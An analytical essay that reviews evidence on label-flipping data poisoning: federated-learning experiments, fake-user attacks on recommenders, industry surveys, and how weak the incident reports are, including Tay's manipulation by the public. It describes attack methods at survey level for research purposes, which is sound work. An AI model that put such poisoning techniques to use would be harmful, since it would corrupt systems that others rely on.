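A small share of malicious participants may be enough to do damage. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* cites an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, in which 4% of the participants flipped labels. Recall for the class they attacked, meaning the share of its images that the model recognised, fell by 10%. The system had no defence, so the result is weak evidence about a well-run one. But an attacker could more realistically control 4% of participants than 20% of a training set.

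Recommendation systems have a related problem because they learn from ratings that anyone can submit. Goldblum and colleagues describe attackers who create fake users and calculate which combination of ratings would do the most damage. A rating acts much like a label, but these attackers add ratings instead of altering existing ones. People worried about label flips in practice might find research on recommendation systems more relevant than the papers on SVMs.

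### What companies fear and what has happened

Researchers have published more on evasion than on data poisoning, but practitioners may worry more about poisoning. Goldblum and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of industry practitioners by Kumar and colleagues, which found that organisations were significantly more afraid of data poisoning than of other attacks on machine learning, including evasion.

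The survey gives only modest support for work on label flips. Its finding covers poisoning as a whole, and companies that fear poisoning may be thinking of bad web data or abusive users. Their fear is also weak evidence of how often poisoning happens. The survey is six years old and predates most companies' involvement with large language models.

Documented incidents would be stronger evidence. Goldblum and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that members of the public manipulated in 2016, but those people taught it through conversation and had no labels to flip. The same passage lists the manipulation of commercial spam filters, but it cites the research attack on SpamBayes rather than a real-world incident.

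*Deep Learning Model Security* states that people have observed real-world label-flipping attacks. Its two examples are an animal classifier that learned to confuse species and a sentiment model trained on positive reviews with negative labels. Both read like textbook illustrations, and neither can count as an incident yet because the source doesn't name a system, victim or date for either.

The lack of a good example of a label attack is a reasonable argument for studying evasion first, but label attacks would also be harder to recognise. When a spammer rewords a message to get it past the filter, the failure is obvious because the message appears in someone's inbox. After a label-flipping attack, the operator may see only that the filter has got worse, which could also happen because users mislabel messages by accident.
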